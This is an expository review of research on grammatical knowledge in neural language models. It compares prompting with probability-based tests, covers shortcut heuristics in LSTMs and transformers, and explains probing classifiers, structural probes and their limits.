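Gemma 4 appears far better at agreement than Llama 3 when the models are asked whether sentences are grammatical, but slightly worse when the test compares the probabilities they assign to sentences. Before assistant training, Gemma 4 scored 85.6% by probabilities and 84.4% when asked. The training reversed that order, mainly by lowering the probability score much more than the other. Some of that fall may be due to the test format, since Chen and Jumelet presented sentences to the assistant versions inside a chat layout and to the original versions as plain text.

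Assistant training barely changed the average score for asking, which went from 70.1% to 69.6%. This fits poorly with Lupyan's suggestion that such training gives models the ability to judge grammar. However, choosing between two sentences is easier than judging the grammar of a single sentence separately from its meaning.

Chen and Jumelet say that probabilities have a measurable advantage over answers only in languages with plenty of text. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the advantage was 22.8 points for the seven languages with the most text and 3.5 points for those with the least, where both methods scored close to chance. But in the largest, it was about 4 points for the first group and 5 for the second, so the difference between the groups seems to apply mainly to small models.

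The results of probability comparisons also depend on how researchers set them up. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.6% when each sentence followed a short statement in the same language, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German". The gain was largest in languages with little text.

### From a score to a claim

Hu and Levy suggest that when the measures disagree, string probabilities correspond to a model's competence and its answers to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had denied that this distinction applies to language models. People can correct a mistake if they have more time, but extra time does not change a model's probabilities, so in Katzir's view its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model may answer correctly once the prompt includes examples or the model has written out its reasoning.

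Their proposal works best for small models, whose probabilities are usually more accurate than their answers. It fits less well with the Chinese result and with Song and colleagues' finding that the largest models did better when asked. If a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a rule, neither does a higher probability for the wrong sentence. Answers also depend on the model's probabilities, specifically those of "yes" and "no" after a question, so treating only sentence probabilities as competence needs justification.

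The right measure depends on the claim. To argue that training on text has given a model a preference for correct agreement, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences in well-matched pairs. To argue that a model can judge sentences as people do, the researcher has to ask about single sentences, give people the same instructions, and report accuracy separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. To argue that a model lacks a rule, the researcher needs evidence that the question itself did not cause the model's errors.

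### Sentences made of "glart"

A recent dispute is about that last requirement. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. They started from "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow". It then means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. They next told the model to pretend that "glart" refers both to a group of alien creatures and to the action of pleasing, and asked about "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". This string has one word too many at the end, but the model called it grammatical. It also accepted a version two words longer.

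Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that even as professional linguists they are unsure how to answer. The prompt leaves unclear whether "glart" can be a verb, whether it takes an object, and whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. If it could take two objects, as "give" does, the sixth word would fit in the sentence. They report that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, gave the answer Murphy's team intended and pointed out the uncertainty about subject and object. They did not repeat the test exactly, since the string they print has five words. They also don't generally recommend judging models by single prompts.

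Murphy and colleagues also tested o3-mini-high on a list of 16 sentences. It identified all 11 ungrammatical ones but rejected three of the five grammatical ones, the opposite of the earlier bias toward "yes". One of the three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which they count as grammatical because Saul could be a prize, perhaps a pet. They also asked the model to draw a sentence's syntax tree according to a particular theory, and it made errors. Lupyan objects that a five-year-old can use language very well without being able to draw such a tree. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the errors might come from the drawing task itself, that their sample was small, and that they had no human scores for comparison. Without those scores, it is unclear how many English speakers would accept the sentence about Saul or reject the extra "glarts".

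## Why passing the tests left the mechanism open

By 2018 several LSTMs preferred the right verb form in most test sentences, but rules much simpler than English grammar would also give the right form in most of them. Researchers then designed tests in which a grammatical rule and a simpler rule lead to different answers. On some of these tests most networks followed the simpler rule, and on others the outcome depended on the networks' training. Such a test can rule out a shortcut that someone has thought of, but it can't show how a model reaches its answer, so some of the same researchers began to examine the networks' internal activity.

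### The first noun

One shortcut is to give every verb the number of the first noun. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* cites two 2018 papers suggesting that such heuristics explain part of the LSTMs' success. One is by Linzen and Leonard, and the other is by Kuncoro and others, separate from their study of network size.

The next table compares the first-noun rule with the grammatical rule on four sentence beginnings, each ending where a verb must come next.

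| Beginning | First-noun rule | Grammatical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The demo tapes from the popular rock singer | plural | plural |
| The lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate | singular | singular |
| The lion that the extremely hungry tigers | singular | plural |
| According to the keepers, the lion | plural | singular |

A model could get the first two right with either rule, even though both examples contain an attractor. Only the last two distinguish between the rules, because their first noun is not the subject of the next verb.

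Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, compared the errors of networks and people to look for shortcuts. They had 384 people read sentence beginnings and choose between "is" and "are". They also trained 40 LSTMs on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural. Both people and networks made more errors when there was an attractor, especially a plural one after a singular subject.

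People made slightly fewer errors after a relative clause, as in "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", than after a prepositional phrase, as in "The demo tape from the popular rock singers". The networks made many more errors after the relative clause, with error rates of up to 30% for those with 50 units and 24% for those with 1,000.

Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks were biased toward short relative clauses. To test this, they took "The lion that the tigers ate" and added "hungry", then "extremely hungry", before "tigers". The verb after "tigers" should be plural and the verb after "ate" singular. As the clause grew longer, the networks made fewer errors on the verb after "ate" but more on the verb after "tigers". They increasingly predicted a singular verb there to match "lion", even though "tigers" always came immediately before it.

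The networks favored one noun or the other depending on how far back the word "that" was. This differs slightly from the first-noun rule but leads to the same wrong answer in long relative clauses. These networks had received the correct answers in training, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

### Turning statements into questions

A more direct way to find out which rule a network learns is to train it on examples that fit two rules and test it on examples that fit only one. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, did this with English yes/no questions. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" when the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can") moves to the front. This fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.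 For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the hierarchical rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

McCoy and colleagues trained networks on 120,000 sentences from an artificial fragment of English with a 66-word vocabulary. The networks had to repeat some statements and turn others into questions. When a training statement had a relative clause in its subject, the networks only had to repeat it. The test required them to turn such statements into questions. The best of the six network designs got only about 13% of these questions entirely right, so the team scored just the first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved.

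The team trained 1,200 networks, and only one design clearly preferred the main clause's auxiliary. It was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, with attention added. Chance also affected the results, since most LSTMs with attention moved the first auxiliary, but one that differed only in its random starting weights was almost always right.

Scoring the first word made the successful design look better than it was, because the network's two most common errors both began with the correct auxiliary. In "Could his newt who can giggle could swim", the network copied "could" to the front without deleting it from its old position, an error English-speaking children also make. In "Could his newt who giggle could swim", it deleted the other auxiliary. The hierarchical rule could not produce that question, and the error did not appear in the child study that McCoy and colleagues cite.

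Wrong answers were also misleading about what a network had encoded. McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the main clause's auxiliary from the network's encoding of the statement. The classifiers did well even with LSTMs that went on to move the first auxiliary. Those networks therefore had the information they needed, and the team concluded that they had learned the wrong rule, which was to move the first auxiliary.

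### A second task

A network that moves the right auxiliary may not have a general preference for rules based on structure. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested for one in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* by adding a task in which networks changed sentences from past to present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with the subject, "zebra". A network that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun would write "swim". As before, the training examples fitted both rules.

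The table gives the percentage of test items on which a network followed the hierarchical rule, as the median of 100 networks. A simple recurrent network is an older design without gates. The two kinds of attention differ in whether they select input words by position or by content.

| Network | Questions | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2 | 4 |
| GRU, no attention | 1 | 4 |
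| GRU, attention by position | 78 | 0 |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64 | 0 |
| Network built around the correct phrase structure | 99 | 94 |

The two word-by-word designs that followed the hierarchical rule on questions followed the linear rule on tense. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a general preference for hierarchy did not lead these networks to the right auxiliary, and say that what did "remains unclear". The only network that passed both tests had received the correct phrase structure of every sentence and combined words accordingly. The researchers take this as a sign that a learner may need syntactic structure built into its design to learn syntax as people do. A year later, *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) extended the negative result to transformers.

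### The effect of the training task

These networks were all trained with a statement as input, and only their output counted toward the error. A language model, by contrast, has to predict every word, including those of the statement. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks: English questions, German questions, passives, tense and simple agreement. Only language modeling led transformers to the hierarchical rule consistently across the tasks. Transformers trained this way were right on English questions 76% of the time on average, and some runs reached 100%. GRUs also generalized hierarchically on questions when trained as language models, but not when only the output counted.

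Ahuja and colleagues explain this by simplicity. The linear rule is simpler if a network only has to choose an auxiliary, but a grammar with phrases may be simpler if the network has to predict whole sentences, because the same kind of phrase appears in several positions. They compared grammars for their agreement data on simplicity and fit. The transformers generalized hierarchically where a grammar with phrases did better in this comparison, but not in a case where a grammar based on word order did better.

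As with agreement in 2016, a negative conclusion about a kind of network turned out to depend on how researchers had trained the network. Futrell and Mahowald cite the reversal as evidence that current language models don't rely purely on shallow heuristics. But Ahuja and colleagues' transformers were small and learned from artificial sentences. Yang and colleagues trained small language models on child-sized amounts of more natural text, and these models stayed near chance on questions, so training a model to predict every word is not always enough.

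The linear rule had not disappeared from the transformers that stopped following it, either. Ahuja and colleagues searched for subsets of attention heads that would follow one rule or the other with the remaining heads switched off. They first tried this on a transformer early in training that answered 30% of the new questions correctly. One subset answered all of them correctly, while another got them all wrong but still handled the familiar sentence types perfectly, as the linear rule would.

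Both subsets remained detectable through most of training, even as the whole network came closer to the hierarchical rule. The search found neither subset in networks with random weights, so the search itself probably didn't create them. When the team added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, it could no longer find a subset that followed the linear one. A model's answers reflect all its parts combined, and these answers didn't show that some parts could still carry out the linear rule.

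### How often a verb occurs

Shortcuts can also depend on particular words. Newman and colleagues had found that models make more agreement errors on verbs to which they assign low probability, but could not explain why. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained new copies of BERT on Wikipedia so that they could count and change how often each word appeared in the training data. They considered three explanations of how BERT chooses a verb form.

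| Explanation | Subject and verb never seen together | Rare verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| BERT applies the agreement rule without error | No loss of accuracy | No loss of accuracy |
| BERT remembers which words occur together | Poor accuracy | Poor accuracy |
| BERT applies the rule but sometimes mistakes a word's number | Little loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |

On grammatical nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 15.6% when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6% when they had not. A model that relied on memorized subject-verb pairs would get half of the unseen ones wrong. This is strong evidence against the second explanation.

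Frequency mattered much more, which rules out the first explanation. When the correct form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the incorrect one, BERT was wrong 2.2% of the time. When the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common, BERT was wrong 62.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, "combat" is 102 times as common as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

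To establish that frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues removed all sentences containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, then put back controlled numbers of those sentences. When they included equal numbers of singular and plural forms, errors fell steadily as the verbs became more common. When they held the frequency of the correct form constant, errors rose as the incorrect form became more common.

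If the third explanation is right, and BERT applies the rule but only mistakes the number of some words, its agreement errors should occur where it has failed to identify a word as singular or plural. These scores could not test that prediction, so Wei and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the number of the subject and of the verb from BERT's hidden states. For verbs that were rare in both forms, the classifiers' combined errors came close to BERT's agreement errors, as predicted.

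The prediction failed for verbs with one form much more common than the other. The classifiers' accuracy in telling whether the rarer form was singular or plural did not depend on how common the other form was, but BERT wrongly chose the other form more often the more common it was. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT has learned the agreement rule but a strong preference for the common form overrides it, or whether BERT has not learned the rule at all. Both possibilities lead to the same errors, and decoding the words' number could not distinguish them either.

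### Rules that nobody has proposed

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, tested models on a French construction in which a participle agrees with an object that comes before it. In "les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" ("the offers that the directors have accepted"), "acceptées" has a plural ending because "offres" is plural. They tested the models against four shortcuts at once: making the participle agree with the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number, or whichever number was more frequent in the words so far.

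On about 68,500 sentences from French books, the four shortcuts were right between 60% and 89% of the time. The best shortcut beat an LSTM, which was right on 80.8% of the sentences, but not a transformer, which was right on 93.5%. On the 3,149 sentences that Li and colleagues picked out because all four shortcuts fail on them, the LSTM was right on 34.9% and the transformer on 74.1%. Shuffling the words before the participle lowered the transformer's accuracy on these sentences to 32.6%, so the model must have been using word order.

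None of the four shortcuts can explain the transformer's result. But Li and colleagues mention another rule that they did not test, which is agreement with the nearest noun before the relative pronoun ("que"). One of their examples is "le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("the number of offers that the director has accepted"). All four shortcuts wrongly predict a singular here, while the untested rule correctly predicts a plural because the nearest noun before "que" is "offres". This rule also depends on word order, so shuffling would disrupt it too. New sentences could rule it out, but some other rule would fit those as well, since any finite set of sentences is compatible with many rules.

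Each such test still strengthens the case for a grammatical rule, because a shortcut that could pass them all has to be more complicated and is usually less plausible. But ruling out a rule doesn't show what a model does instead, as the tense task demonstrated for the word-by-word networks.

Ahuja and colleagues found a similar puzzle in transformers with a single attention head in each layer. These models answered about 70% of the new questions correctly, but the search found no subset of heads that followed either rule. The models may have worked in some third way, or the search may have failed because there were so few heads to choose from.

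Showing that the subject affects the verb doesn't identify the mechanism either. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) points out that this influence could come from a statistical heuristic or from a general rule.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) goes further by comparing constructions. It estimates how much each earlier word contributes to the choice of verb in Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. The model did well where it relied on the true subject, and only slightly better than chance in the one construction where it failed to identify the subject. The paper concludes that the LSTM's success is not a "Clever Hans" effect, named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

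### The call to look inside

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of the field, traces attempts to analyze language networks back to well before the recent rise of deep learning. Linzen and colleagues recorded the activity of a few units in their network in 2016, and such work became an organized line of research in 2018. That year, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues wrote in *Under the Hood* that Gulordava and colleagues' accuracy scores did not make clear which components of the LSTM store or process syntactic features, or how the network represents them. To find out, they trained classifiers on the network's internal states.

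Their paper won the best paper award at BlackboxNLP, a workshop first held in October 2018 at a major conference on language processing. Linzen was one of its three organizers. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, describe its purpose as looking inside the "black box", because neural networks had made language systems more accurate but harder to understand. The workshop also welcomed behavioral work, and one main theme was how performance changes when researchers systematically alter a network's input. It received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up, but Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, recalls that research on interpreting networks was still only a small niche of the field.

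In 2019, Lakretz and others made the complaint more sharply in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They wrote that the debate over whether LSTMs discover the structure of language or use only surface patterns had "mostly relied on" behavioral evidence. They proposed to study the LSTM as neuroscientists study a brain, by following individual units as the network retained whether the subject was singular or plural until it reached the verb.

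## Reading grammatical information from hidden states

Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to decode a property of a sentence from a model's hidden states. Probes have recovered grammatical number, the links between words, and whether a sentence is grammatical. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it to predict words. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that probes' success at recovering sentence structure from a model did not predict how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair.

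### Training a probe to read number

Giulianelli and colleagues used probes, which they call "diagnostic classifiers", to study Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM. They ran 1,000 sentences through it, each with five words between subject and verb, and recorded its activations at every word. They labeled each recording "singular" or "plural" to match the sentence's main verb, then trained the classifiers to predict the label from the activations, without changing the LSTM.

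The simplest kind of probe gives each unit a weight and adds up the weighted activity:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe predicts "plural" if the score is above zero and "singular" otherwise. Researchers then test it on hidden states from new sentences. If the two labels are equally common, guessing is right half the time.

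Giulianelli and colleagues sorted their test sentences by whether the LSTM had given the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. In the upper layer, the probe was right 90% of the time on sentences the LSTM got right and 62% on those it got wrong, averaged over the words of the sentence. In the lower layer, the figures were 74% and 57%.

Part of this difference is expected, because the LSTM calculates its next-word probabilities from the upper hidden state, so just before the verb the probe reads the same numbers that produce the error. The timing of the difference is more informative. The team trained a separate classifier for each position from the subject to the verb, using sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. When the LSTM went on to choose the wrong verb, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before the attractor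 appeared, so the LSTM had encoded the subject's number poorly from the start.

In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers' accuracy fell further after the attractor, to below 50%, while in the sentences it got right, accuracy dipped only slightly. Giulianelli and colleagues describe the number information as gone, but accuracy below chance would also fit a network that had switched to the attractor's number.

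Classifiers trained at the subject did poorly when tested on later words, but those trained between the subject and verb worked fairly well on one another's positions. The LSTM seems to store grammatical number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. A probe may therefore fail at a word where number is still encoded, because it was trained on a different form.

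### Nudging the hidden state

Giulianelli and colleagues next used the probes to change the LSTM's behavior. They stopped the network just after the subject and had the probes predict the number of the verb. They then compared the prediction with the correct answer and shifted the hidden state h a little in the direction that reduced the probe's error E:

new h = h − 0.5 × (∂E/∂h)

The last term is the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when each unit changes slightly. The team adjusted the LSTM's memory store in the same way and ran the network on the rest of the sentence.

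The nudge raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava and colleagues' original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. There are only 41 original sentences, so the first increase is three more correct answers, 35 instead of 32. The second increase is better evidence because correct answers rose from 261 to 279 out of 369, although the nonsense sentences are variations on the same 41. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the LSTM had slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests". The nudge reversed this, mainly by making "suggest" less probable.

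The nudge tests whether the rest of the network responds to what the probe reads. If the probe had picked up a pattern that the LSTM ignores, shifting that pattern should not have affected the verb. The shift persisted through later words and also changed the gates, which the team had not touched. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed about the same, so the nudge did not disrupt the network in general. Still, six of the nine errors on the original sentences remained. The nudge also used the right answer, so it cannot make a language model more accurate on its own.

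### Sentence structure as distance

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tried to recover the structure of whole sentences rather than a single two-valued feature such as number. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "keys" depends on "rust", "cabinet" depends on "keys", and "to" depends on "cabinet". *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) defines the syntactic distance between two words as the number of links on the path between them.

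| Pair of words | Positions apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| keys, rust | 4 | 1 |
| cabinet, rust | 1 | 2 |
| keys, cabinet | 3 | 1 |
| to, rust | 3 | 3 |

The attractor "cabinet" is next to the verb in the sentence but farther from it in the tree than the subject is. If hidden states reflect the tree, some measure of distance between them should show this. The structural probe calculates the distance between words i and j from their hidden states:

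distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

B is a table of weights that converts the difference between two hidden states into a new list of numbers. The double bars with the exponent mean that the probe squares these numbers and adds them up. The probe uses the same B for every sentence, and training adjusts B to make the calculated distances as close as possible to those in the reference trees.

Suppose that B places "rust" at (0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1). The squared distance is 1 from "rust" to "keys", 1 from "keys" to "cabinet", and 1² + 1² = 2 from "rust" to "cabinet". All three match the distances in the tree. Squared distances suit the purpose better than ordinary ones because the ordinary distance from "rust" to "cabinet" would be about 1.4 instead of 2.

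A program turns the distances into a tree by connecting all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. Researchers then count how many links of the reference tree it recovered. The resulting tree links "keys" and "rust" but doesn't show which depends on which. A later version, the Polar Probe, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also examines, predicts the direction and type of each link as well.

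Hewitt and Manning found a suitable B for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier model built from LSTMs, but not for their simpler baseline representations. According to *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a critical review of research on syntax in language models, these baselines contained information only about individual words. Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that the geometry of BERT's and ELMo's hidden states implicitly contains entire syntax trees.

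### Present, learned or used

Researchers train a probe on correct answers, so it might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. A probe for grammatical number, for example, could memorize that "cabinets" is plural if the hidden state showed which word the model had just read. To limit this, researchers usually keep probes small so that the probes do not "dig" for information, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) puts it.

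Hewitt and Liang proposed a more direct check in 2019, called the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In a hypothetical example, a probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success could come from memorization. A probe that scores 93% and 70% has a selectivity of 23 points and is better evidence about the model, despite its lower score on the real task. Agarwal and colleagues chose linear probes partly because Hewitt and Liang had found them highly selective.

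Control tasks can't establish that a model uses the information a classifier finds in its hidden states. *Schrödinger's Tree* treats this as a separate reason for caution. In an earlier experiment, McCoy and colleagues' classifiers could identify the main clause's auxiliary in networks that then moved a different one. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg, 2018) reports a similar result for Basque, where noun endings show both number and role in the sentence.

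Ravfogel and colleagues removed these endings and trained an LSTM to restore them. The LSTM learned only this task and could read the whole sentence, so it was not a language model. They then trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at a word, whether that word was grammatically connected to the nearest verb. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for sentences with the verb "da" ("is"). Always choosing the more common answer would give 62.4% accuracy.

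| Probe | Network restored the right ending | Network restored the wrong ending |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 70.2 | 56.2 |
| With one hidden layer | 75.6 | 69.3 |

In the linear probe's results, the network's errors seem to coincide with missing information about the verb. The more powerful probe recovered much of that information even when the network was wrong, so the conclusion depends on the probe. Another set of classifiers identified the noun's number 74.7% of the time when the network had restored the wrong ending. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the hidden states largely contained the information needed for the right answer.

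### Thirty-two models and BLiMP

Agarwal and colleagues compared 32 models to test whether the structure that probes recover helps models choose grammatical sentences. If it does, models with more recoverable structure should choose grammatical sentences more often. The models ranged from 14 million to 8 billion parameters and included versions of GPT-2, BERT-like models and Llama 3.

The team trained three kinds of syntax probe on about 40,000 newspaper sentences, with reference trees from an automatic parser. The first was the structural probe, and the second was a variant with a more constrained B. The third predicted which word each word depends on, so it also had to get the direction of the links right. To reduce the influence of word meaning, the team subtracted each word's initial representation, which is the same in every sentence, from its later hidden states. They trained the structural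 probe on every layer of each model and kept the layer where it recovered the most links in newspaper test sentences.

They then applied the probe to the grammatical sentence of every minimal pair in BLiMP and calculated the share of links it recovered. Separately, they measured the model's accuracy on the same pairs by comparing probabilities. Each model contributed one point to a regression:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

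The table gives the results for the structural probe. The slope β₁ is how much accuracy changes with the probe score. The p-value is the probability of finding a relation at least this strong if none existed. Agarwal and colleagues corrected the p-values in the last three rows because they tested 13 groups of constructions. Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation in accuracy between models the probe score accounts for, and it can fall slightly below zero.

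| Sentence pairs | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Reflexive agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |

Across all of BLiMP, the probe score accounted for about 5% of the differences between models. The structural probe's variant accounted for about as much, and the probe for direction had a slope of zero. Models with better probe scores were, if anything, slightly less accurate on subject-verb agreement, which should depend on finding the subject. Of the 13 groups, only reflexive agreement showed a significant relation, and only with the structural probe and its variant.

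Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this relation has to do with syntax. They also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, with targets from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it occurs with. The probe compared only words of the same part of speech, so it should have measured the general quality of the hidden states without measuring syntax. Yet it significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken", with an adjusted R² of 0.299, so a single significant relation can arise without a syntactic cause.

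This calls for caution about the result on reflexives but does not explain it. Agarwal and colleagues report in their appendix that the control probe did not predict accuracy on reflexives, and that including it in the regression barely changed the structural probe's slope. Another possible cause they mention is that nearly all the models score close to 100% on these pairs, so the relation depends on very small differences.

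They also looked at single links. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate", because it shows which noun the verb has to agree with. They picked the two agreement sets and the two filler-gap sets that had been hardest for models in the original BLiMP study. For each sentence pair, they checked whether the probe had recovered the critical link and whether the model had preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

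How low that is depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe found two thirds of the links and the model independently got two thirds of the pairs right, both would succeed in 4/9 of cases and both would fail in 1/9, so their results would match 56% of the time. So the observed rates are about what one would expect if the probe's success on a sentence were unrelated to the model's.

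### Why the probes did not predict accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing fails to reveal the syntactic knowledge behind the models' choices. But the models may instead have been too similar for any measure to predict the differences between them. Their overall accuracy ranged only from about 78% to 86%, and the regression had only 32 data points. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the overall slope of about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model with a probe score 15 points higher would be 4.5 points more accurate, which is more than half the gap between the worst and best models. The regression therefore did not find a relation, but it can't rule out a fairly strong one.

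The narrow range does not explain the results for critical links, because accuracy on those four sets varied widely, from under 50% in some models to 80% or more in others, and the comparison was between individual sentences within a model. Another comparison within models was also largely negative. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly better on the pairs they got right than on those they got wrong. That result is weaker evidence, because the sentences in a set come from one template and have nearly the same tree, so their probe scores would probably be similar anyway.

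The critical links thus favor the view that these probes miss something the models rely on. The models may still use sentence structure to choose verbs. Each probe read only one layer, usually in the first half of the model, which was chosen because it gave the best trees for newspaper text. The structural information the model uses could be in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

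A model also needs more than a tree to choose a verb. To prefer "aggravate", it has to connect the verb to "prints" and represent "prints" as plural, and the structural probe tests only the connection. Giulianelli and colleagues' probes read number, the feature that determines the verb form, and were clearly more successful when the LSTM was. This difference in what the probes test may explain why the two studies came to such different conclusions about probes, although the studies also differ in the type and number of models.

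### Probes for grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without identifying any links. Earlier researchers had shown that string probability separates the two poorly unless the sentences come in matched pairs. Wang and colleagues tested whether hidden states separate them better. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighboring words. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the copies using the hidden state at the end of each sentence, usually at the final punctuation mark.

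They tested it on sentences with much subtler errors. The table gives approximate ranges for six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. CoLA is a collection of about 10,700 single sentences from the linguistics literature. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation.

| Test | Probe | Average log probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP in pairs, accuracy | 80–88% | 75–80% |
| BLiMP unpaired, AUC | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
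| CoLA, AUC | 0.75–0.82 | 0.64–0.69 |

The probe's largest advantage was on unpaired sentences, where the meaning of the message affects probability most. The comparison is less clear on pairs, since Agarwal and colleagues, who tested some of the same models, reported scores of about 78% to 86% by total probability. The probe also did worse than probability on some constructions, such as ellipsis, in which a speaker leaves out words the listener can supply.

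Wang and colleagues then checked whether the probe had only learned to recognize unlikely sentences. They gave it pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was worse than probability at identifying the more plausible sentence. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and test. A new probe that received the sentence's log probability along with the hidden state did not consistently do better than the original.

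Li and Kim used an even simpler method, the mass-mean probe. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of ungrammatical ones (μ₀) and took the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After centering the hidden states around zero, the probe multiplies each number in a new sentence's hidden state x by the corresponding number in θ and adds the products. It classifies the sentence as grammatical if the sum is positive. Since θ is calculated directly from two averages, the probe has little opportunity to learn a complicated rule of its own.

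Li and Kim fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP in 25 models. They counted it as successful on a set of sentence pairs if it was at least five percentage points more accurate than a probe fitted to shuffled labels and the difference was statistically significant. It succeeded on 13% of the sets in the smallest model (14 million parameters) and 94% in the largest (14 billion). In a related test on single English sentences, the probes classified only about two thirds correctly, even in the models with the strongest signals.

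Their most direct test of probability reversed its usual relation to grammaticality by fitting probes to the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected only improbability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical and would fail on new sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some it rose. This is stronger evidence that the probe does not depend on string probability than a low correlation would be.

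Grammaticality was less completely separated from other properties. Probes fitted to grammaticality succeeded on 11% of tests of properties such as plausibility and factual truth, compared with 56% of tests of other grammatical contrasts. After Li and Kim removed from θ the part it shared with those properties, the probes still detected grammaticality about as well as before, except in some of the smaller models.

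Probes also showed where in the sentence the signal appears. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error occurs at "likes". Probes fitted to the error itself found a signal, but those fitted to the word before it did not. The models therefore register the error when they process that word, before the sentence ends.

### Probe scores as a measure of competence

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue from probing results that a model's hidden states give a more direct measure of its competence than its output does, since output reflects performance. They call tests of output "psycholinguistic", whether researchers compare probabilities or ask questions, and tests of hidden states "neurolinguistic", by analogy with studies of the brain.

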